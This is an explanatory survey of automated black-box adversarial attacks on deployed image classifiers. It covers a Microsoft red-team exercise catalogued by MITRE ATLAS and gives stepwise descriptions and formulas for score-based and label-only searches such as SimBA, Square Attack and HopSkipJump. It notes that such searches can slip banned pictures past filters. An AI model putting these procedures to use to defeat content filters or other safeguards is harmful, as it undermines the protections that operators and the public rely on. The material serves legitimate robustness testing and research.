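# Automated generation of images that make deployed vision models misclassify

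## What does an automated misclassification tool do?

An image classifier is a computer model that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as species of animal or kinds of road sign. Writers also use the term loosely for other vision models that return a decision about a picture, such as whether two faces match. An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered so that the classifier gets it wrong, although the correct answer has not changed, as when a person still sees a cat in an altered picture of a cat.

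An automated misclassification tool searches by trial and error for images that a classifier gets wrong. It alters a picture, sends it to the classifier, and uses the prediction to choose the next alteration. It repeats this until the classifier errs or the tester gives up. Security teams run these searches on their own models to find weaknesses early. An outsider can run the same kind of search to get a banned picture past a filter, without seeing the model's inner workings.

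### An exercise at Microsoft

In February 2020, Microsoft's Azure Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems before outsiders do, targeted a new Microsoft product for running AI workloads "at the edge", meaning on devices close to where the data is produced rather than in a distant data center. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalog of attacks on AI systems, lists this as case AML.CS0011 and classifies it as an exercise, not an incident. MITRE, an American nonprofit research organization, compiles the catalog from real-world observations, red-team demonstrations and academic research.

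The entry has five steps. The team first gathered information about the model inside the product, then identified and obtained the publicly available base model. Third, it queried the public version, sending one picture and reading one response per query, and analyzed the responses. Fourth, it built an automated system that "continuously manipulated" an original picture until the model's answer was wrong, keeping the changes too small for the human eye to notice. Last, it fed the altered picture to the target, which misclassified it.

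The queries in the third step went to the public version of the model. An early write-up of the exercise, on the *Case Studies Page* of the project that became ATLAS, lists offline evasion followed by online evasion of the product. So the team appears to have run the search on a stand-in and sent the product only the finished image. That makes the case an example of transfer as well as search, because an image the team made on one model also fooled another. It also means that someone watching the product's traffic would probably have seen nothing odd until the end.

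The entry does not give a success rate or query count, name the product, or cite any report of the work. Readers cannot tell whether the team fooled the model with one picture or with hundreds. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), which announced the catalog's forerunner, offers some assurance by stating that Microsoft and MITRE had vetted the attack behaviors in that forerunner as effective against production systems. The case is good evidence that such a search can work against a commercial product, but it does not show how often.

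### The loop

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 attacks on image classifiers and concluded that most of them share the same underlying structure. The searches among them have six parts:

1. A starting picture. Normally the classifier gets this one right, since an error on a picture that it already misreads would prove nothing.
2. A transformation family, which is the set of alterations the tool may try. It might contain changes to single pixels, or rotations, or edits to the background.
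3. The query.
4. An objective, a number that the tool computes from the response to measure how close the picture is to causing an error.
5. A rule for keeping or rejecting a change. The simplest is to keep the change if the objective improved and otherwise to go back to the previous picture.
6. A stopping rule. The tool may stop at the first error, or when further steps no longer help, or when it has used up its query budget, the largest number of queries that the test allows for each picture.

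The Azure entry gives only some of these details. It mentions an original picture, queries and a search that ended in a misclassification, but omits which alterations the system tried, what it measured and how it chose among its attempts. Nobody could therefore rebuild the tool from the entry or compare it with a published method.

Many classifiers return a confidence score for each class, usually as probabilities that sum to one. A tool can use as its objective the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Suppose a classifier with three classes receives a picture of a cat and returns 0.62 for cat, 0.30 for fox and 0.08 for dog. The margin is 0.62 − 0.30 = 0.32. The tool alters a few pixels, the scores move to 0.55, 0.38 and 0.07, and the margin falls to 0.17, so the tool keeps the change. If the next change raises the margin to 0.21, the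 tool discards it. The search succeeds once the margin drops below zero, because a wrong class then has the highest score. Scores are useful to the tester because they show progress while the classifier's top answer is still "cat".

In this example any wrong answer would do, and researchers call such an error untargeted. A targeted search must produce one particular wrong answer. In Suya and colleagues' notation, x is the picture, δ the change, f the classifier and c(x) the true class. An untargeted search succeeds if f(x + δ) ≠ c(x), and a targeted search succeeds if f(x + δ) = ŷ, where ŷ is a class the tester picked in advance. The natural objective for a targeted search is the score of the chosen class minus the highest score of any other. If the tester had insisted on "dog" above, the search would have started at 0.08 − 0.62 = −0.54, much further from success than the untargeted search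 was.

### The limit on the change

Both goals assume, as Suya and colleagues state, that the altered picture has the same true class as the original. Without some limit on δ, that assumption fails. An unrestricted tool could paint a fox over the cat, and the label "fox" would then be correct. Tests therefore set a perturbation budget, which is the largest change allowed.

There are two common ways to measure the change. One is the largest change to any single pixel, called the ℓ∞ norm of δ. The other is the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. The two can disagree widely about which of two alterations is larger. In a gray picture of 28 by 28 pixels (784 in all), with brightness from 0 to 1, suppose a tool shifts every pixel by 0.1. The largest change is 0.1 and the total squared change is 784 × 0.01 = 7.84. If the tool instead turns one black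 pixel white, the largest change and the total squared change are both 1. A cap of 0.1 per pixel therefore allows only the first alteration, while a cap of 1 on the total squared change allows only the second.

Both numbers are convenient substitutes for a measure of what a person sees. They suit pixel noise far better than rotation, which changes many pixel values but leaves the object easy to recognize. MITRE defines adversarial data more broadly, as inputs modified to produce a desired effect in the model. Under its definition, the change is usually limited but doesn't have to be, because some attackers don't care whether a human notices.

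### Where the idea came from

Biggio, Corona and colleagues presented the search as a short algorithm in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (which first appeared in 2013 and went online in 2017). They demonstrated it on a simple classifier that separated handwritten 3s from handwritten 7s by a single score, positive for a 3 and negative for a 7. Starting from a 3, the algorithm repeatedly changed the picture slightly to lower the score. Each step changed the total gray level by 10 units, up to a limit of 5,000. Whenever the total change exceeded the limit, the algorithm pulled the picture back to the edge of the permitted region, and it stopped when further steps gained almost nothing. The classifier eventually classified the picture reliably as a 7, although it only weakly resembled one. *AdversariaLib* (2016), which describes a software library that includes the same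 demonstration, shows both the first picture whose score reached zero and a later one with a lower score. Biggio and colleagues continued past the first error because a defender can correct a picture that barely crosses the threshold by moving the threshold slightly, so a picture misclassified with high confidence is more useful to an attacker.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to a picture, by total squared change, that would make a deep network give a chosen wrong answer. They found one for every picture they tried, on every network they studied, and the changes were hard to see. In one display of everyday photographs, the altered versions were all classified as "ostrich". On handwritten digits, changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel, on the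 0-to-1 scale, reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still got 51 percent of them right. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size, which is why searching for a change works better than adding random noise. Pictures made for one digit model also fooled five others, but very unevenly, with error rates from 2 to 87 percent.

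### Gradients, when the model is open

Both groups could look inside the model, so they could compute the gradient, which is a list of how fast the objective changes when each pixel gets slightly brighter. The gradient shows which way to change every pixel at once, so there is little need for trial and error. Backpropagation, a standard computation, produces the whole list in a single backward pass through the network.

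Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the attack to one step. Their fast gradient sign method computes

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

and adds η to the picture. Here J is the cost that training tries to make small, θ stands for the model's parameters, y is the correct class, and ∇ₓ J is the gradient of the cost with respect to the pixels. The method keeps only the sign of each entry, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by exactly ε, the full amount that a per-pixel cap permits. On a photograph, an ε of 0.007 was enough to change the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading image network of the time. That is about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record. With ε at 0.25 on handwritten digits, a simple classifier got 99.9 percent of the altered pictures wrong. A stronger network got 89.4 percent wrong, with an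 average confidence of 97.6 percent in its mistakes. These are results on small models from 2014 and say little about error rates today, but the one-line formula is still the easiest way to see what a gradient attack does.

Gradients can also fail to give a useful direction. When Biggio and colleagues applied their method to neural networks that flagged malicious PDF files, it often stalled after a few steps because the networks' scores were almost flat far from the boundary between the classes. They got past this by adding a second term to the objective that moved the file toward known harmless ones.

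### What a closed model gives back

MITRE distinguishes full access, in which the attacker knows the model's architecture, parameters and classes, from black-box access, in which the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. It says black-box searches are generally less effective and need more queries, but require much less access. Without access to the gradient, a naive tool could estimate it for a 784-pixel image of a digit by changing each pixel slightly in turn and querying the model after each change, which takes 784 queries for a single step. An ordinary color photograph has many thousands of values, so the same method would take many thousands of queries per step.

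The two kinds of access are not always clearly separate. MITRE classifies the Azure team's search as black-box optimization, but the team had obtained the public base model and may have been able to inspect its internals. In another Microsoft exercise in the catalog, also from 2020, the red team used a valid account to get into the network and took the model file and training data. It then prepared its adversarial inputs offline, with full access to the model, before sending them to the live service.

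The loop cannot run on targets that permit no trial queries. The tester has to work instead on a substitute, a model that the tester has full access to and uses to guess how the hidden one will behave. Biggio and colleagues trained substitutes on 100 PDF files labeled with the target's outputs, and evaded the target nearly as often as when they had full knowledge of it.

Where queries are possible, everything depends on what comes back. Suya and colleagues distinguish three kinds of feedback:

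- All scores. The service returns a number for every class, and the tool can compute the margin after each query. This is practical mainly when there are few classes.
- The top few scores. Google's Cloud Vision service drew on tens of thousands of labels when Suya and colleagues wrote in 2023, far too many to list in a reply, and models from Clarifai, another vendor, returned scores for at most 200 classes. The tool can compute the margin only while the correct class and its nearest rival both appear in the list.
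- Only a label. A face-recognition utility, for example, may answer "match" or "no match" and nothing else. The tool then learns whether the margin is above or below zero, but never how far.

Suya and colleagues thought a deployed classifier would most likely return its top few scores, but they found only one published attack designed explicitly for that kind of feedback. Most of the query-based attacks they surveyed assume the classifier returns either scores for every class or just a label.

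## How does the search use confidence scores?

A tool can compute the margin from the confidence scores, but the scores do not indicate which pixels to change next. Published methods choose the changes in two main ways. Gradient estimation compares the margins of slightly different pictures to estimate which direction lowers the margin, then takes a step in that direction. Random search tries a change and keeps it if the margin falls. Both methods compare margins, so in this form they do not work against a service that returns only a label.

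### Estimating a gradient from scores

The naive method of changing one pixel value at a time is known as finite differences. For a small change h in the i-th value, the estimated slope is:

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x)] / h

Here f is the margin, x is the picture, and eᵢ is a list of zeros with a single 1 in position i, so that only the i-th value changes. The tool uses one query for f(x) and one more for every value in the picture. A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so one estimate takes 150,529 queries. Each step needs a new estimate, and a search may need hundreds of steps.

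A much cheaper estimate comes from changing every value at once, in a random direction. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, give the version that many attacks use:

ĝ = (1/m) Σᵢ [f(x + μuᵢ) − f(x)] / μ · uᵢ

Each direction uᵢ is a list of random numbers, one for each pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. μ sets how far the tool moves along that direction, and m is the number of directions it tries. This takes m + 1 queries, regardless of the picture's size.

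The fraction measures how steeply the margin rises along uᵢ. Multiplying it by uᵢ gives a list that points whichever way along uᵢ raises the margin. Each list is wrong for many pixels, but the errors are random and tend to cancel, so the average of the lists approaches the true gradient as m grows.

For example, a picture might have three gray pixels with brightness values a, b and c, and a margin of g = 2a − 3b + c + 0.3, so the true gradient is (2, −3, 1). At the starting picture (0.5, 0.4, 0.2), the margin is 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.3. This example uses directions made of plus and minus ones, which simplify the arithmetic and average out in the same way. With μ = 0.01 and the direction (1, 1, −1), the picture becomes (0.51, 0.41, 0.19) and the margin falls to 0.28. The change in margin divided by μ is −0.02 / 0.01 = −2, so the estimate is −2 × (1, 1, −1) = (−2, −2, 2), which has the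 right sign for b and c but the wrong sign for a. The directions (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1) give the estimates (0, 0, 0), (6, −6, 6) and (4, −4, −4). The average of all four estimates is the true gradient, (2, −3, 1).

With three pixels, the tool saves no queries, since trying four directions takes five queries and testing each pixel in turn takes four. It saves queries on large pictures, where it can get a rough answer from far fewer directions than there are pixel values.

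Once it has an estimate, the tool takes a projected step:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ − η·ĝ)

The tool moves the picture against the estimated gradient by a step size η, and the projection Π then brings the result back within the perturbation budget. Under a cap of 0.05 per pixel, a pixel that started at 0.50 and would have dropped to 0.42 stops at 0.45. The tool then estimates the gradient at the new picture and repeats.

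### From millions of queries to thousands

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) still tested pixel values one at a time. It measured the objective with each value raised slightly and then lowered by the same amount, which is more accurate than changing it in one direction but takes two queries per value. Its largest target was Inception-v3, a network trained on ImageNet, a public collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Inception-v3 takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so a full gradient estimate would have required 536,406 queries.

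At each step, ZOO estimates the slope for only 128 values and changes only those. It also searches for a small pattern of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarges it to full size before adding it to the photograph, which cuts the number of values from 268,203 to 3,072. The objective uses the logarithms of the scores because a well-trained network often gives nearly all its probability to one class, and logarithms make small changes in the other classes' scores easier to see. A second term in the objective penalizes large changes to the photograph.

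On 150 photographs, ZOO caused an error 88.9 percent of the time within 1,500 steps, or up to 384,000 queries per photograph. An attack with full access to the model succeeded 100 percent of the time, with changes about a third as large. Chen and colleagues also tried to get a photograph of a bagel classified as "grand piano" after the ordinary search had failed on it. They enlarged the pattern in stages, to 64 and then 128 pixels a side, and concentrated on the regions that had already changed most. The search first succeeded at step 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries at 256 per step.

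In *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) switched to random directions. They used natural evolution strategies (NES), a method for optimizing a function whose derivatives are unknown. The goal in NES is to improve the average objective over a cloud of random pictures around the current one. Estimating the gradient of that average gives a random-direction estimate like the one above. The researchers drew the directions in opposite pairs, u and −u, which makes the estimate steadier. Random directions in a space with so many dimensions are almost at right angles to one another, so each new one adds information the others lack.

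In their main targeted test, they chose a wrong class at random for each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures and searched for a change of at most 0.05 per pixel that would make the model output that class. They succeeded on 99.2 percent of the pictures, with an average of 24,780 queries. In a harder test on ten pictures, they looked for changes that would keep producing the chosen error while the picture was rotated by up to 30 degrees either way. This took an average of 3.78 million queries per picture, even with a looser cap of 0.1.

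Ilyas and colleagues also dealt with services that return only the top few scores. In a targeted search, the chosen class is usually missing from that list at first, so the tool has no score to raise. They therefore started from a picture that belongs to the chosen class. The tool then makes it more like the original picture in stages, keeping the chosen class on the list throughout.

*AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018) bases each step's estimate on a single random direction, the minimum, which takes two queries. These estimates are very rough, but the tool can take many steps with the queries that one careful estimate would use. After the first success, it averages over more directions to shrink the change to the image, though Tu and colleagues found little further benefit beyond four.

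AutoZOOM also searches a smaller space, with about 1 percent as many values as the full picture. It enlarges the small pattern to full size either by plain resizing or with part of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress pictures and then restore them. In a targeted test on 50 ImageNet photographs, ZOO succeeded on 76 percent with an average of 2.2 million queries. AutoZOOM succeeded on all 50, averaging 13,525 queries with the autoencoder and 14,229 with plain resizing.

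ZOO searched the same reduced space in that test, so most of the difference must come from using random directions instead of single pixels. The smaller space also mattered, because AutoZOOM could not succeed within 200,000 queries at full size. The autoencoder's benefit barely justified training it.

### Trying a change and keeping it

With only one direction u per step, AutoZOOM's estimate is always a multiple of u, so the picture can only move forward or backward along u. Random search makes no estimate and keeps the trial picture if its margin is lower than the current picture's.

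Take the three-pixel picture again, and let the tool change one pixel at a time by 0.1:

| Query | Change tried | Picture (a, b, c) | Margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | (0.5, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.3 | starting point |
| 2 | lower a | (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.1 | keep |
| 3 | lower b | (0.4, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.4 | reject |
| 4 | raise b | (0.4, 0.5, 0.2) | −0.2 | misclassified |

The class flips at the fourth query, without the tool changing c or measuring that b matters most. A tool using finite differences would have used four queries to estimate the gradient and a fifth to check the altered picture. By moving all three pixels, it would have reached a margin of −0.3, which is lower than the search needed. Real classifiers are not linear like this one, but random search makes a similar tradeoff on them, wasting some queries on bad guesses but using none to estimate the gradient.

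Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, turned this procedure into a method called SimBA, which takes fewer than 20 lines of code. It works as follows:

1. Query the original picture and record the probability of the correct class.
2. Pick a direction at random from a fixed list and cross it off, so that it never comes up again.
3. Add a small step in that direction and query. If the probability of the correct class falls, keep the change.
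4. If it does not fall, subtract the step instead and query again. Keep that change if the probability falls, and otherwise leave the picture alone.
5. Go back to step 2 until some other class has the highest score.

SimBA follows the probability of the correct class instead of the margin. The two usually fall together, and the stopping rule is the same.

In the simplest version, each direction is one color value of one pixel. Another version uses smooth wave patterns that spread over the whole picture, taken from the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. When Guo and colleagues tested random directions on a network called ResNet-50, either adding or subtracting lowered the probability for 98 percent of the smooth patterns but only 73 percent of the single pixels. Smooth patterns therefore waste fewer queries, but they also restrict the search, so on some pictures it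 never finds an error.

The directions on the list are all at right angles to one another, so no step undoes an earlier one and the size of the total change is predictable. After T kept steps of size ε, the ℓ2 norm of the change is √T·ε. With the step size of 0.2 that Guo and colleagues used, 100 kept steps give a change of 2.0, and 400 give 4.0. A tester who wants fewer queries can take larger steps and accept a larger change.

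On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with any wrong answer allowed, SimBA succeeded 98.6 percent of the time with an average of 1,665 queries. The smooth version averaged 1,283 queries and succeeded 97.8 percent of the time. A later version of the NES attack averaged 28,174 queries in the same comparison and succeeded 85.4 percent of the time, with changes twice as large as SimBA's. Query counts are hard to interpret without knowing how much each method was allowed to change the picture. In targeted tests, SimBA averaged 7,899 queries and AutoZOOM averaged 13,525, but AutoZOOM's changes had an average ℓ2 norm of 26.74 against 9.53 for SimBA, and the networks were different.

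### Square patches

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, kept the rule of accepting only improvements but chose the trial changes far more carefully. Under a per-pixel cap of ε, their method runs like this:

1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide. Each stripe raises or lowers each color by the full ε, at random. Query the result.
2. Choose a square at a random position.
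3. For each of the three colors, choose at random between raising and lowering, and set the whole square to the original picture plus ε or minus ε accordingly.
4. Query. Keep the new square if the margin fell, and otherwise restore what was there.
5. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares, and stop at the first error.

The squares start at 5 percent of the picture's area, and their area halves eight times over a budget of 10,000 queries. In a 224-by-224-pixel picture, their sides shrink from 50 pixels to 3. Early squares make large, crude changes, and later ones make small corrections. Almost every pixel stays at the edge of its permitted range throughout the search, because successful changes under a per-pixel cap usually end up there.

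A square suits convolutional networks. Their first layer slides a small filter over the picture, perhaps 3 by 3 pixels, and computes a weighted sum of the pixels under it at each position. A change can affect that sum most when it covers every pixel under the filter. If the tool may change 36 pixels, a 3 by 3 filter fits inside a 6 by 6 square in 4 × 4 = 16 positions, a 4 by 9 rectangle in 14, a 3 by 12 rectangle in 10, and a 2 by 18 strip in none. Scattered single pixels cover only part of the filter at any position.

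Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that a square, or the shape closest to one, always gives the most positions. The proof covers only the largest possible effect on the first layer, so it does not guarantee that the model's final answer will change. The experiments are more persuasive. On ResNet-50, with a cap of 0.05 per pixel, the full method averaged 73 queries. Replacing the squares with rectangles raised the average to 93, and replacing them with the same number of scattered pixels raised it to 339. Choosing the sign separately for every pixel in the square, instead of once per color, raised it to 153. Without the striped starting pattern, the average was 91 and the median rose from 11 to 26.

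In these untargeted tests on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the search never failed on ResNet-50. Inception-v3 was harder, with an average of 197 queries and a failure rate of 0.3 percent. On VGG-16, an older network, the median number of queries was one, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half the pictures.

Square Attack needs a different version when the limit is on the total squared change, because changing one area more leaves less for the rest. This version picks two square windows, erases the change in one, and uses the freed allowance to change the other more. Under such a limit on ResNet-50, it failed on 0.7 percent of pictures, against 12.7 percent for SimBA with smooth patterns. Its average of 616 queries was slightly higher than SimBA's 582, but only because it included difficult pictures that SimBA failed to solve. On the pictures that these two methods and a third in the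 comparison all solved, Square Attack averaged 287 queries and SimBA 563.

### Two newer designs

By 2020, attacks could fool an ordinary research model in under 100 queries on average, leaving little room to reduce the number of queries on easy pictures. Later work has looked for other improvements.

Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) designed *GreedyPixel* to make changes that people would not see. It first ranks the pixels by how much they seem to matter, using the gradient of a substitute model, so this step needs no queries to the target. It then works down the ranking one pixel at a time. Each of the pixel's three colors can go up or down by the full cap, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. The method queries the target with all eight and keeps the best one if it lowers the margin.

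This is thorough but takes many queries on large pictures. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of photographs in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels. One pass over all 1,024 pixels takes 8,192 queries, or eight per pixel, and GreedyPixel fooled its target on every picture with an average of 1,997. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, so 20,000 queries cover only 2,500 of them. On ResNet-50, GreedyPixel succeeded on 60.0 percent of ImageNet pictures within 20,000 queries and on 98.1 percent within 100,000. The cap on the change to each pixel was 4/255, or about 0.016, less than a third of the cap in the Square Attack tests, so the two methods' query counts are not directly comparable.

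Ranking the pixels by importance with the substitute model raised the success rate at 20,000 queries only from 54.9 percent, with the pixels in random order, to 60.0 percent. A ranking from the target's own gradient, which a black-box tool cannot obtain, raised it to 86.1 percent. The substitute's ranking was evidently a poor match for the target's.

GreedyPixel's changes are hard to see. Wang and colleagues asked 30 people which altered pictures they could not tell from the originals. On CIFAR-10, 47 of 50 GreedyPixel images were judged indistinguishable, against 8 of 50 for MCG, a method that trains a network to generate the changes. However, GreedyPixel needed more queries to achieve this than MCG, which averaged only 745.

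*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, September 2026) describes RIBA, a method meant to get more information from each query. Random search discards rejected trials, whereas RIBA stores every trial with its result and trains two small models on the collection. One, the critic, is a tiny neural network that predicts how close a given change will come to causing an error. The other, the actor, holds an average and a spread for every value in the change and draws new trials from them.

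After each query to the target, RIBA updates the critic 40 times and the actor 120 times, using only the stored results. The critic is an open model, so RIBA can compute its gradient exactly and use it to improve the actor. In effect, RIBA uses its past queries to build a rough local copy of the target's scoring for one picture, and it starts from scratch for each new picture. As in ZOO, using logarithms of the scores was important. Without them, the average number of queries on CIFAR-10 rose from 107 to 579.

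Krone and colleagues ran RIBA, Square Attack and SimBA on the same pictures with a limit of 10,000 queries. The table gives the average number of queries in successful runs, with the median in brackets.

| Method | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Inception-v3, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 233 (116) | 1,567 (1,021) | 1,154 (690) |
| Square Attack | 147 (67) | 221 (31) | 204 (102) |
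| RIBA | 107 (50) | 239 (66) | 311 (79) |

RIBA and Square Attack succeeded on at least 99 percent of images in every test, while SimBA succeeded on only 80 to 85 percent on ImageNet. RIBA's clearest advantage was on ResNet-18, but Krone and colleagues had tuned its settings on that network and dataset. The ImageNet results were mixed. On Inception-v3, Square Attack was quicker on typical images, but RIBA averaged fewer queries on the hardest 5 percent, with 2,069 against Square Attack's 2,779.

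ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a network that cuts the picture into patches and compares them, instead of sliding filters across it as a convolutional network does. RIBA had the lower median on this model. Krone and colleagues suggest that Square Attack's stripes, which were designed for convolutional networks, work less well on transformers. That is plausible, but Square Attack had the lower average, so it must have done better on the pictures that took RIBA longest.

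### When each approach does better

Square Attack is a sensible first choice for a tester who wants any error from an ordinary convolutional network in as few queries as possible. It needs no substitute model, and its only important setting is the initial size of the squares. RIBA is worth trying on the pictures where Square Attack fails, and GreedyPixel makes more sense when the pictures are small or the change has to be very hard to see.

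Random search also has an advantage on models whose gradients are misleading. Some defenses leave the scores almost flat around each picture, or make them slope the wrong way, so gradient attacks fail even though adversarial images exist nearby. Researchers call this gradient masking. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested attacks on a handwritten-digit model of this kind, allowing changes with an ℓ2 norm of up to 2.5. The model still classified 36.0 percent of the digits correctly under a gradient attack with full access and 100 restarts, and 32.4 percent under Bandits, a black-box method that estimates gradients. Under one run of Square Attack, it classified 2.4 percent correctly. Square Attack makes large changes and checks the result, so it does not depend on the slope at the starting point.

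Gradient estimation is a better fit when time matters more than the number of queries. The tool can choose all its random directions in advance and send the trial pictures together, whereas a random search needs each answer before the next trial can be chosen. RIBA can also work in batches. Sending eight pictures at a time cut its average on CIFAR-10 from 107 rounds to 24, although the total number of pictures rose to about 190. Averaging over directions also helps if an operator adds random noise to the scores as a defense, since one misleading score can make a random search keep a bad change.

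These methods can find only errors that the model actually makes. Krone and colleagues tried RIBA on 100 CIFAR-10 images against a model that had undergone adversarial training, meaning it was trained on adversarial images to resist them. RIBA succeeded on 18 percent of the images, with an average of 1,117 queries per success. A strong gradient attack with full access to the model and up to 10,000 steps had the same success rate, so hiding the gradient gave that model no extra protection.

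## How does the search manage with only a label or very few queries?

Searches that use confidence scores depend on small changes in the margin. In the earlier example of the cat picture, the first change lowered the margin from 0.32 to 0.17, so the tool kept it. With only a label, the service would have returned "cat" before and after the change, and the tool could not have detected the improvement. Finite differences fail for the same reason. If the label stays the same when a pixel gets slightly brighter, the estimated slope is zero, and for most pictures this happens at every pixel.

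Labels become informative near the decision boundary, which separates the pictures the classifier gets right from those it gets wrong. At the boundary, a tiny change to a picture in one direction alters its label, while the opposite change does not. Label-only methods therefore start from a picture the classifier already gets wrong, even if it looks nothing like the original. They move it towards the original, keeping it misclassified, until the remaining difference is within the perturbation budget.

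### The Boundary Attack

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the first effective method of this kind for deep networks and ordinary photographs. Their Boundary Attack works like this:

1. If any error will do, fill a picture with random pixel values, and redraw it until the classifier returns a wrong class. If the error must be a particular class, start from a real picture of that class.
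2. Add a little random noise, adjusted so that the picture stays at the same distance from the original. This is a sideways step.
3. Move the picture slightly towards the original.
4. Query. Keep the new picture if the classifier still gets it wrong, and otherwise go back.
5. Repeat until the steps towards the original have shrunk almost to nothing.

The tool adjusts both step sizes as it goes. If the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a sideways step, about half of those steps should stay on the wrong side. A much lower share means the steps are too long, so the tool shortens them.

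The final changes were about as small as those from attacks with full access to the model. On ResNet-50, the median squared change was less than half that of a standard gradient attack by Carlini and Wagner, and a third larger than that of another, DeepFool. But the search took about 1.2 million queries per picture, averaged over 20 pictures. A tester who only wants a change that people won't notice can stop far sooner. In one targeted run, the search started from a photograph of a Dalmatian and moved towards one of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, the picture showed a cat with no visible trace of the dog, but the classifier still labeled it a Dalmatian.

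The Boundary Attack never uses gradients, so gradient masking does not stop it. Brendel and colleagues tested it on networks protected by defensive distillation, a training method that had seemed to make networks robust but only flattened their gradients. The fast gradient sign method failed completely on these networks, but on handwritten digits the Boundary Attack needed only slightly larger changes than on an unprotected network.

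### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack discards every trial that the classifier gets right, although each one gives some information about where the boundary lies. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses those trials to estimate which way the boundary faces. Each round finds the boundary, estimates its direction, and steps away from it on the misclassified side. The next round returns to the boundary, usually at a point closer to the original image.

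In the three-pixel example from the previous section, the original picture is (0.5, 0.4, 0.2) and its margin is 2a − 3b + c + 0.3 = 0.3. The tool now receives only the sign of the margin. Suppose it starts from (0.2, 0.7, 0.8), which the classifier gets wrong.

To find the boundary, the tool queries the picture halfway between the two. The classifier gets that one wrong, so the boundary must lie in the half nearer the original. The tool then queries the middle of that half, and so on:

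| Query | Position on the line (0 = original, 1 = start) | Answer | Boundary lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | wrong | 0 and 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | right | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | wrong | 0.25 and 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | right | 0.3125 and 0.375 |

Each query halves the interval, so after ten queries its width is 1/2¹⁰, or 1/1024, of the line. The true crossing is at one third, and the tool has placed it between 341/1024 and 342/1024. The tool takes the end of this interval that the model misclassifies, which is very close to (0.4, 0.5, 0.4).

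From there it sends out probes, which are copies of the picture with a small random change. The direction estimate is

v = (1/B) Σ φ(x + δu_b) · u_b

Here x is the image at the boundary, B is the number of probes, u_b is the random direction of each probe, and δ is the probe's length. The value φ is +1 if the classifier misclassifies the probe and −1 if it classifies it correctly, so the average points into the region of misclassified images.

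In one example, the tool makes three probes with δ = 0.01. The model's answer is wrong for the directions (1, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, 1), so the tool keeps them unchanged. The answer is right for (1, −1, 1), so the tool reverses that direction to (−1, 1, −1). The three directions add up to (−1, 3, −1). The margin falls fastest along (−2, 3, −1), so the estimate from three one-word answers is only about 15 degrees off.

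The first step along this direction is as long as the picture's distance from the original, here 0.245. If the classifier got the new picture right, the tool would halve the step and try again, but the classifier still gets it wrong. Another ten halvings bring the picture back to the boundary, now at a distance of 0.098 from the original. The shortest distance at which any error exists is 0.080, so one round has removed most of the unnecessary change. The round took 24 queries. The random search in the previous section, which used the classifier's scores, needed only four, but it stopped at its first error, at a distance of 0.141.

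### Why photographs take thousands of queries

Ten halvings would be far too few for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values. Chen and colleagues set the probe length to the distance from the original divided by the number of values, so at a distance of 30 each probe is about 0.0002 long. With so many dimensions, a random direction runs almost parallel to the boundary, and a probe of that length typically moves only about 0.0000005 towards or away from it. After ten halvings, the picture could still be 0.03 from the crossing, and nearly all the probes would return the same label, giving the tool almost no information. The method therefore keeps halving the interval until it is about one 58-millionth of the line's full length, which takes 26 queries.

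The probes take many more queries, starting with 100 in the first round. The number grows with the square root of the round number, so the fourth round uses 200, and 1,000 queries are enough for only about five rounds. The method also subtracts the average answer from each probe's answer, which makes the estimate steadier when most of the probes fall on one side of the decision boundary.

Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on 100 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50. The table shows the median ℓ2 distance between the altered picture and the original.

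| Queries | Boundary Attack, any error | HopSkipJump, any error | Boundary Attack, chosen class | HopSkipJump, chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.86 | 9.75 | 87.49 | 71.99 |
| 5,000 | 31.95 | 2.30 | 82.91 | 38.79 |
| 20,000 | 2.71 | 0.84 | 40.92 | 10.95 |

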